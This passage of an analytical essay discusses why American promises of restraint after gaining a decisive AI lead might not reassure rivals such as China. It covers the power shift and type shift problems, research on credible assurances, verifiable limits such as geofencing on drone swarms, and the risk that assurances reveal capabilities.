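With most of these measures, a penalty that looks severe now may look trivial to a country that has gained overwhelming power (the *power shift problem*). Suppose dominating its rivals would be worth 100 to the United States, and it would lose 20 in reputation and 30 in confiscated chips by breaking its promise. The total penalty of 50 wouldn't be enough to deter it, but would be if the advantage were worth only 40, for instance because the rival expected to catch up within a few years. The same measures could therefore reassure a rival that expects a short American lead but not one that expects a permanent lead. The chips may also lose most of their value if powerful AI makes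 new ones cheap to produce.

The *type shift problem* is that intentions change. A rival may believe the current president and still worry about the next one. In the model above, even a sincere promise wouldn't stop the rival from attacking if it thought there was more than a 10% chance that a restrained government would turn aggressive after gaining the advantage. American elections alone might persuade the rival that the chance was above 10%.

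There is some evidence that assurances can work in less extreme cases. Patell and Guest cite research by Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, who found that a reputation for restraint makes a state's assurances more credible, and a survey experiment by Takei on East Asia, which suggests that fear of losing face can help make them believable. But in ordinary disputes the promising state still depends on others, who can punish it later if it breaks its word. A state with overwhelming power would no longer be constrained in this way.

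American behaviour in 2026 would also make the promises hard to believe. Trump boasted at the United Nations about leading China, and CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* notes that the National Security Strategy says AI "will decide the future of military power". A Chinese official who hears those statements and then a promise of restraint has good reason to give the promise the least weight. The officials who made the statements may not see the problem if they assume that America's peaceful intentions are obvious.

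Rivals would probably put more trust in narrow limits that they can check. Patell and Guest suggest *geofencing*, which stops a weapon from working in certain places. Its software only has to establish where the weapon is, which is much simpler than deciding who started a war. A state that shows off a drone swarm could let foreign engineers confirm that the drones shut down when they cross an agreed line. The owner could still remove the limit later, or build a second swarm without it. But such a limit could make surprise attacks with that swarm slower and riskier, which might be enough to reassure a rival that was already unsure whether to worry.

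Trying to reassure a rival can also reveal a capability. Patell and Guest warn that new rules for secret AI weapons, or a change to the Pentagon's policy on autonomous ones, might suggest that the United States has made a breakthrough. The danger is greatest when the rival did not know that such a weapon was close. A government that wants to reassure a rival would do better to start with limits on systems the rival already knows about, and to agree on them before it next demonstrates an impressive capability.
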